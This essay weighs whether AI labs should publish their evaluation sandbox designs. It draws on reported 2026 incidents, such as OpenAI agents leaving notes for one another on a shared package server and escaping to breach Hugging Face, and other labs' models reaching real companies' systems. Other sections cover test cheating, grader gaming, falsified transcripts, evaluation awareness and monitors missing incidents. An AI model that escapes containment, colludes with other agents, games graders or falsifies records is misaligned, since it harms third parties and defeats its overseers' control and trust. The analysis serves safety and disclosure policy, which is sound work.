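The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work. AISI publishes a great deal, so this is the closest thing to direct evidence that public material helps a model understand its situation. AISI also warns that agents could include sensitive details in requests to outside services, either through their own reasoning or because a web page contains hidden instructions to do so. Outsiders could then learn what an agent has discovered about its sandbox, even if the lab has published nothing.

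### Thousands of attempts, or one

In Swire's model, a hidden pit works best against the first trespasser. The model weighs five factors, and its results vary greatly with how a lab runs its tests.

| Factor | Thousands of parallel attempts | One attempt in a fresh environment |
|---|---|---|
| How well the hidden defence works the first time | Matters little, because most attempts come later | Matters a great deal |
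| Number of attacks | Thousands, at little cost to the model | One, though it may include many commands |
| Learning from each attack | Every refusal or error shows what a layer blocks | Only within the attempt |
| Sharing what was learned | Possible through shared files, memory or further training | None, if the testers wipe everything afterwards |
| Changes to the defence | Usually none until the run ends | New names, addresses and layout each time |

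In every row, secrecy helps the lab less in the parallel case. The lab may even do the sharing itself during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, so a trick that worked in one attempt can become more common in later ones. In a test the weights stay fixed, so separate copies need some channel between them to share a trick, like those that OpenAI's agents found in October.

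There may be many attempts even if no model sets out to escape. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At the lowest rate, 10,000 runs would include 780 in which the model tried to cheat. Many of those would only involve searching the web for the answer, but AISI also saw models attack systems that were not the target, including the ones they were running on.

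Suppose each serious escape attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and reading the design doubles that chance. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of an escape, design secret | Chance of an escape, design published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18% |
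| 780 | 54% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

In this invented example, publishing the design matters most when the number of attempts is moderate. Whether or not the lab publishes, the risk is small with one attempt and the sandbox is almost certain to fail with 5,000. A lab that expects thousands of attempts needs a much better sandbox and can't rely on keeping the design secret instead.

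Real attempts aren't independent, since a barrier that stops one will usually stop others like it. Anthropic reports that prompt injection attacks, which plant instructions to mislead a model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts, even though the attackers could adapt as they went. The rate would have been about 9.5% after 100 independent attempts. These were attacks on a model, not by one, but they suggest that risk can grow more slowly with repetition than the formula implies.

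The case for secrecy is strongest when the model gets a single attempt in a fresh environment. It has no earlier failures to learn from, and it could get much of the same information from a published design. But a single attempt can last for hours, and OpenClaw needed only a few rounds of prompting to learn a good deal about AISI's platform. The attempt is therefore like that of Swire's single trespasser only if someone is watching and stops it early.

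### When the answers are online

A model can spoil a test without leaving the sandbox. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes "solution contamination", in which a model finds information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. All the rates below are lower bounds.

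| Test | What the models did | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws), CAISI's own version | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

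Looking up answers was rare, but it may become more common as models improve. CAISI found four successful cases on Cybench, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its predecessor o3. Both were among the most capable models it checked, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. CAISI's *Background* describes a larger effect elsewhere. The evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching for answers, and when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

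The highest rate in the table came from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the test it had kept partly private by mixing public tasks with unpublished ones. But the models were exploiting loose scoring, which they could do without having seen anything in advance.

Openness also helped evaluators catch these problems. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how public records of SWE-bench runs let outsiders later assess how far a loophole had affected the leaderboard. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' records that they ran the test without internet access, which CAISI had left on. It has since moved its coding tests offline, and its hacking tests can use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites. Publishing this part of a sandbox's configuration lets readers compare scores and reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

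### Does a familiar environment give the test away?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, would make a model look safer than it is if the model behaved better when it suspected a test. It can also make a model look less safe than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent.

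Testers often measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, which misses many cases. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The newer model identified tests more often when asked after an interaction (45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%) but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an estimate based on the model's internal activity that it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Signs of awareness appeared in the internal activity alone in 6.5% of turns, and the model stated its suspicion in 1.1%.

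Such internal measurements are still not very reliable. Donnelly and colleagues used their § symbol to check three families of methods. The best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A published environment could make models more aware that they are being tested if they learned to recognise it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and the computer system for the model under test, to make an in-house version that imitates Anthropic's Claude Code much more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the in-house version to be the less test-like of the two 74% of the time. AISI attributes this to greater realism, so the result doesn't necessarily support secrecy.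 The public version sometimes gave models suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, which would look odd even to a model that had never heard of Petri.

The task seems to give a test away more than the surroundings do. On ordinary coding jobs, the best model could tell AISI's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the job offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models found the simulation more test-like than real use. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, without being asked, in 36.3% of these cases when it reasoned first, and a preview version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reached a similar conclusion about models with downloadable weights, whose awareness depended on how plausible the task was and not on how realistic the scenario looked. If that holds generally, publishing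 a sandbox's layers will raise awareness less than publishing its scenarios.

Hiding everything doesn't solve the problem either. AISI points out that an environment stripped of identifying detail can signal a test by its emptiness.

The effect on safety claims is already disputed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident. In that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions OpenAI's evidence from a honeypot test, in which a forbidden shortcut lay within reach. The post argues that the set-up was easy to recognise, since in about half the runs Astra reasoned in writing about how it would be graded. This doesn't prove that thinking about grading made Astra behave well, but OpenAI itself lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its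 results. Tests modelled on a famous incident may also become easier to recognise as more accounts of it enter training data.

### Canary strings, private tests and changing environments

A canary string is a unique run of characters that an author puts in a document so that others can trace it. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any page that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, the document was probably in its training data. After staff shared a working malicious prompt in an internal chat, Anthropic used a canary string to detect whether any of its agents picked up the prompt.

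A canary string has an unusual advantage for a sandbox design, because the lab that publishes the design usually also chooses the training data for the models it will test there, and can make sure that pages containing the string are filtered out. AISI can't do this, because it tests other companies' models. But paraphrasing or translating the text removes the string, so a filter that looked only for a string in the original posts would miss the Chinese and Japanese news reports on OpenAI's sandboxes. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have seen the page, and the string can't stop a model from reading the page during a test.

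Keeping the tasks private is a stronger measure, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it blocks only one of five ways a model can get an undeserved score. The training data may still include the source material for a question, such as the published case reports behind a medical test. It may also include events the model is supposed to predict, or so many similar questions that the model can follow a pattern without the intended reasoning. The model may also find the answer during the test. OpenAI addressed part of this problem when it tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws that might have been in its training data, so OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months.

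Testers can also give every run new file names, addresses, passwords and layouts. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before the test and reporting scores on both the original and the altered tasks, since a large gap suggests that the model relied on familiarity with the originals. A lab could publish the program that generates the environments and keep secret only the random number used to generate each one. That would closely follow Kerckhoffs's principle, with the program as the public design and the number as a secret key that the lab replaces every time.

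Variation works less well if the generator has only a few templates, because a model can learn to recognise them. It also doesn't change the isolation. Even if the files and passwords are new in every run, the virtual machine and egress filter are the same, and so are any flaws in them.

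## Would openness have prevented the sandbox failures of 2026?

Publishing OpenAI's sandbox design might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because one of its causes was visible in the design. Publishing designs would probably have done little to prevent the failures at Irregular, a testing contractor, where the people running the tests believed internet access was off when it was on. Publishing the incidents had a clearer effect. After OpenAI described what had gone wrong, Anthropic searched its own records and found more incidents.

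### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in containers with no direct internet access. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server that could fetch packages from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this server. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the server, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. By May 26, some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

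In July OpenAI used the same environment for ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server to get out of the sandbox, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of servers there and downloaded four private code repositories.

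OpenAI had several chances to stop this.

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After the package server crashed, staff found that an intruder had administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, told its maker about a flaw and resumed testing on July 7 |
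| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two companies worked this out by comparing their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation.

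OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report once it finished its review. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", including the release of details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The 37-page report came out on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement.

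OpenAI said it had tested the sandbox and that its controls had balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It also said that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that system did not then cover these tests. The claim may also overstate how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior.

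### What the outside investigators could not establish

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

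The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had already worked out the answers from ExploitGym's public paper and code. But the paper described a check on whether the solver had used the intended method, and the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.

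This episode supports both sides. Public material let the agents cheat, as a defender of secrecy would expect. However, the attack arose from a difference between the published test and OpenAI's private version. If the agents had known how OpenAI scored its version, many might have submitted their answers and stopped. The scores would have been worthless, but the agents might not have attacked Hugging Face.

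OpenAI limited METR's investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreed terms also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how OpenAI responded and how the behavior arose in training. METR's report therefore examines the agents but does not assess the sandbox.

The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers. Roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications they found were all small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also never learned why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, so nobody knows whether the cheating would have worked.

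The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI did later invite the investigators back twice and give them a much fuller set of records, which greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting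 and redaction.

### One contractor and several labs

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to test environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, which let Claude reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

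In one incident Claude entered a real company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. In the third it broke into a company's application after failing to reach its fictional target. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account on July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

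Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and gives the investigators wider access than OpenAI's did, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

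Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. OpenAI reported one in the contractor's environments on August 4, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Meta confirmed another on August 5. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real one had a website with the same name (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One of Anthropic's incidents had involved a similar coincidence.

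Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular replied that the failure was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues. Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the contractor had since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Irregular also published a report, which drew criticism for leaving questions unanswered (Techmeme, *AI evaluation lab Irregular's report on its role in hacking incidents*).

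The contractor's role explains only part of what went wrong. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment architecture, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic accepted a similar criticism of itself in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had usually checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

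### Incidents at AISI, Google and OpenAI

On August 4, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's hacking tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure was in controlling how the model used it.

The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had also entered real companies' systems. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) lists the case alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The classification below leaves Google out because the number of victims isn't enough to tell whether a design, a setting or an unknown flaw was to blame.

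OpenAI had another failure on September 20, when a research model used an overlooked egress route to contact a chatbot outside the company. This time OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem quickly, but shutting the model down took hours. OpenAI announced the incident within days and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

### What could a reader of the design have seen?

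A design document leaves out settings and software versions, and it can't show how staff will respond to an alert. The table sorts the failures by whether a design document would have shown their cause. The causes come from the organisations' own accounts and from Green. Entries marked "judgement" are guesses about what a competent outside engineer would have noticed.

| Failure | Type | Could a reader of the design have seen it? |
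|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a package server | Design | Yes (judgement) |
| That server could reach the internet | Design | Yes (judgement) |
| The server had flaws its maker did not know about | Zero-day | No |
| OpenAI had not fixed a publicly known Linux flaw | Configuration | No |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the tests | Design | Only if OpenAI had published what they covered (judgement) |
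| OpenAI let the tests continue after several warnings | Slow response | No |
| Irregular's environments had internet access by mistake | Configuration | No, since the design would probably have shown it as blocked (judgement) |
| Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence | Design | Yes (judgement) |
| A fictional target had the same name as a real website | Test task | No, but a reader of the task could have checked (judgement) |
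| AISI allowed internet access | Design | Yes, but AISI already knew |
| OpenAI overlooked an egress route in September | Design or configuration | Unclear (judgement) |
| OpenAI took two and a half hours to shut down the model | Slow response | No |

OpenAI's package server is the best example for advocates of publication. An engineer who read that the agents must not communicate but all used one server would have had good reason to ask whether they could leave messages on it. METR's researchers understood that the product was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The engineer might also have asked what else the server could fetch from the internet at an agent's request.

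Fixing the design would also have helped against the zero-days. Even someone who didn't know about the server's flaws could have seen that a flaw there could open a way out. If OpenAI had supplied packages from a store without an internet connection, agents that took over the server would still have needed another way out. OpenAI removed the server from this research environment after the breach, which suggests that it could have managed without it earlier, though perhaps its research would have suffered.

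This answer is easier to reach in hindsight. OpenAI's engineers knew more about the server than any outside reader would have, and they accepted the risk. Another general post like OpenAI's from 2024 would not have exposed the problem. To expose it, OpenAI would have had to list the shared services that agents could use and what those services could reach.

OpenAI would also have had to act on outside warnings. One of its own teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and testing continued. An outsider's warning about a possible problem could easily have received less attention than that direct observation. Public criticism is harder for a company to overlook than a message between teams, so OpenAI might have responded better, but this doesn't show that it would have.

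Publishing the sandbox designs looks much less likely to have prevented the failures at Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access because Anthropic believed this was true. A design document written by the same people would probably have repeated the mistake, and outside reviewers would have approved a barrier that did not exist. Reviewers could still have asked what would happen if that barrier failed, because a design that depended on one setting was weak even when the setting was correct.

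Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address both problems without publishing sandbox designs. Testers must block internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants them to check that each task is solvable and to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no connection. Watching the test in real time is a backup in case these precautions fail.

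The September failure is the closest we have to a test of publication, but it is a weak one. OpenAI outlined its new sandbox design on August 26. When a model found a way past OpenAI's controls 25 days later, the company's own monitoring detected it. But the outline was general, OpenAI was still implementing the design, and outsiders had had little time to study it.

### Did secrecy work any better?

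Keeping the details of its sandbox unpublished did not protect OpenAI from its own models. The agents could explore the package server from inside the sandbox, and they shared what they found. OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6, but agents were back on the internet by July 8, within a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI trained the main research model while agents were already using the message board and reaching the internet. Its later review found that training had rewarded some of the agents' attempts to get around restrictions, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. The model could therefore have learned from experience to look for ways around restrictions, even if OpenAI had kept every document about the sandbox secret.

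OpenAI and Anthropic attribute none of these escapes to a published sandbox design. But the incidents involved no thief or foreign agency trying to enter a sandbox from outside, so they don't show how much a published design would help one. They also give little reason to keep a design secret from the model under test, at least for the parts of a sandbox that the model can explore for itself.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

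Nobody at Anthropic knew about the January incident for about seven months, so the company had nothing to share. Irregular had not noticed the open connection either. If Anthropic had noticed the incident when it happened, it could have warned Irregular, which could then have checked the environments it ran for other customers. That might have prevented Anthropic's later incidents and possibly those at Meta and OpenAI.

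The incidents were so rare that they were hard to find by reading transcripts. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Checking whether the test machines could reach an outside address would have exposed the problem much sooner. For this kind of failure, sharing incidents could help only after the checks had improved.

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents fairly quickly once it knew about them. It identified them on July 24, told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27, and published its report on July 30. OpenAI and Meta disclosed their incidents within the following week. A faster warning could have saved a few days, which would have mattered only if Irregular was still running tests with the connection open.

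By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that an intruder had taken over the package server, and the next day they privately told the server's maker about the flaw. If OpenAI had also warned other labs that agents were attacking the services around their sandboxes, Anthropic might have started its search two weeks sooner. A warning in July would have come too late to prevent the incidents of January and April, but it could have led Irregular to close the connection earlier.

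Hugging Face might also have benefited from a prompt warning. OpenAI later established that its agents had used publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May 13. It found no evidence connecting its agents' activity there in May to the July breach, but a warning could have encouraged Hugging Face to look for exposed credentials and cancel them. In July an agent found 14 more that worked. Again, OpenAI would have had to notice and understand what its agents were doing before it could warn anyone.

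The July disclosures still favor prompt openness about incidents, though none of them required anyone to publish a sandbox design. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover intrusions that two of the victims had missed.

### What outsiders could check

In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credits the labs for reporting the incidents but objects that nobody else could "discover, reproduce, or verify" them. Publishing a sandbox's design would help with each of these three tasks to a different degree.

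Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and Green notes that independent investigators have kept finding traces of agent activity on public websites. But Hugging Face could not identify the model from the evidence it had, and two of Anthropic's victims detected nothing. They needed better monitoring of their own systems or a call from the lab, and a description of the lab's containers would not have helped them.

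Outsiders can't reproduce the behavior or repeat Anthropic's experiments without access to the same models, however much they know about the sandbox. Anthropic could restart its models from particular moments in the original transcripts and change the evidence they saw. It also simulated the package incident. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

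Holz's point about verification is the strongest of the three, because the labs' first accounts can be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. In September, after more analysis, the company decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding it was in a simulation, and that its behavior had been reckless. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. It has since released the transcript of the package incident so others can examine the evidence.

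If a lab had published its design, people could check after an incident whether it had built the barriers it described and whether it had ignored a weakness that readers had pointed out. But they would still depend on the lab for the logs, transcripts and alert history. METR had far more of this material than the public and still could not answer several important questions.

Green asks whether sandboxing is enough to contain AI agents, and describes the post as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. The history it recounts gives reason for doubt. Green criticises OpenAI for failing to act on what its team saw in May, and for rebuilding the package server in July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Agents later used that flaw to attack OpenAI's own network. Models were still escaping in September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its defences.

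Both labs now say they need several kinds of protection. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended, but it also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails. Anthropic's new monitors, which review transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident in testing because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its separate system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior.

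## Does a duty to publish make labs more careful?

A duty to publish might make a lab more careful even if no outsider ever finds a flaw, because managers who expect customers to read about a weak sandbox have a reason to strengthen it first. Disclosure rules in other fields have sometimes had this effect, mostly where the public received a simple fact and could act on it. A sandbox design is more complex, and none of the four main legal regimes for frontier AI requires labs to publish one.

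### What Brandeis meant by sunlight

Advocates of openness often say that sunlight is the best disinfectant. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court, cited this as an existing saying in *Other People's Money* (1913), in an argument about bankers' fees. Investment banks sold companies' shares and bonds to the public and kept a commission, often a huge one. J. P. Morgan & Co. received $5.1 million from one railway's $170 million bond issue, essentially for getting others to sell the bonds.

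Brandeis thought small investors put up with such fees partly because they didn't know about them. He wanted every circular and advertisement to state the bank's commission in "good, large type". A bank charging a reasonable fee had nothing to fear, he argued, but investors would "strike" against an unreasonable one by refusing to buy, and fees would come down without any law to set them. His evidence was thin. In the spring of 1913 the London public had taken only about 10% of nine new issues worth $136 million, and a newspaper put this down to resentment of middlemen, but Brandeis acknowledged that money was tight at the time.

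In Brandeis's example, the banker already knows how large the commission is, so expert review would tell the banker nothing new. The kind of publicity Brandeis wanted presses a firm to fix problems it knows about and would rather leave alone, while expert review finds problems the firm has missed. OpenAI had both kinds of problem before its agents breached Hugging Face. Its package server had flaws that nobody knew about, and its staff had seen several warnings and let the tests continue.

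A disclosure can help engineers find flaws without putting pressure on the lab's managers, or put pressure on managers without helping engineers. Suppose a lab publishes a 40-page sandbox design, and an engineer notices that two supposedly separate machines write to the same log server. The lab fixes the problem, but no customer has read past the first page and the lab's managers feel no pressure. Now suppose another lab publishes one line saying that its models got past a sandbox boundary five times last year and that the slowest shutdown took nine hours. No engineer could locate a flaw from that, but a hospital choosing between this lab and a competitor could understand it, and the lab's managers would feel pressure because they know that.

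Brandeis also thought that filing a statement of the facts only with officials would be nearly useless, like a food law that let manufacturers send their list of ingredients to a government department and leave it off the label. An earlier British law on company promoters had largely failed, partly because the statement went only to a public official and partly because investors could waive their right to it.

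### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County came close to testing the idea with restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast an exposé of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade card of A, B or C. Inspectors had visited the kitchens for years, but without giving letter grades, and restaurants had not had to post the results prominently. Before the cards appeared, only about a quarter of restaurants had hygiene good enough for an A.

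*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined restaurant inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with quarterly sales and hospital admissions. After restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose by about 5%, and a restaurant's sales began to depend on its hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had also become cleaner.

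Other researchers treated this as the leading example of disclosure that works, until Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that the evidence did not support crediting grading with the fall in illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

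The estimated effect depends on which counties Los Angeles is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admissions fell from 100 to 75 in Los Angeles, from 100 to 95 in Northern California, and from 100 to 77 in a neighbouring southern county without cards. The cards seem to have prevented 20 admissions if the comparison is with Northern California, but only two if it is with the neighbouring county. Ho and colleagues ran the test on southern counties that had not changed their rules and found the same apparent effect there. They also objected that the original study left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella. And because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, chance variation can easily look like an effect in a study covering only a few years.

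In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California. The cards may still have worked, because the improved study designs that Ho and colleagues tried could have missed even a substantial benefit.

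The higher inspection scores don't prove that restaurants became cleaner either, because scores also depend on how strictly inspectors grade. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's findings of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. It also reports better hygiene at franchised branches of restaurant chains. Restaurants had good reason to want an A once diners could see it, but the evidence that fewer people got sick is weak. A lab could likewise improve its score on a published safety measure more than it improves its sandbox.

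### Letters after a data breach

Laws on data breaches are a closer comparison, since they concern computer security and require a company to admit a failure. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. The states passed these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that already had one with states that did not.

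In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used US Federal Trade Commission figures on identity theft from 2002 to 2009.

The effect is modest. Companies may have protected data better to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or recipients may have protected themselves, for instance by cancelling a card. Only the first would mean that disclosure made companies more careful. The figures also depend on what victims reported, and a letter may prompt someone to notice and report a theft, in which case the study would understate the benefit.

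These laws require companies to disclose incidents but not the layout of their networks. Any good they did is therefore a reason to publish incident reports, but little evidence about whether to publish designs.

### When publicity changes conduct

Brandeis's argument and the two bodies of evidence suggest four conditions. The last column of the table applies them to a lab that describes its sandbox in a blog post.

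| Condition | Restaurant grade card | Data-breach letter | Published sandbox design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers understand it | Yes, it is one letter | Mostly | No |
| Readers can act on it | They can eat elsewhere | They can protect themselves and perhaps leave the company | Customers can, but few people harmed by an escape are customers |
| Someone other than the firm supplies the facts | Yes, an inspector | No | No |
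| The firm must disclose bad news | Yes | Yes | No |

A design fails the first condition unless someone explains it in plain language, which journalists sometimes do. The inspection files in Los Angeles didn't lead to grade cards until a television station showed dirty kitchens on the evening news, and after the Hugging Face breach, journalists picked out the most awkward decisions from a long technical report. So a published design could create pressure indirectly, if an expert who reads it can explain in a sentence what is wrong.

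The second condition is harder to meet. Customers buy a model for what it can do, and the sandbox in which a lab tests a different, unreleased model has little effect on them. Investors, large corporate customers and the lab's own engineers have more leverage, and legislators have more still. All of them would find a diagram harder to use than a few comparable figures, such as how many times a model got past a boundary and how long the lab took to stop it. Neither figure would help an intruder much.

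### What current law makes labs publish

Three American states have passed very similar laws on frontier AI. They apply in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

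California's SB 53 came first. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists ten topics that a lab's framework has to cover (AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025)). The two closest to sandboxes are how the lab secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A lab could cover both topics truthfully without describing any sandbox.

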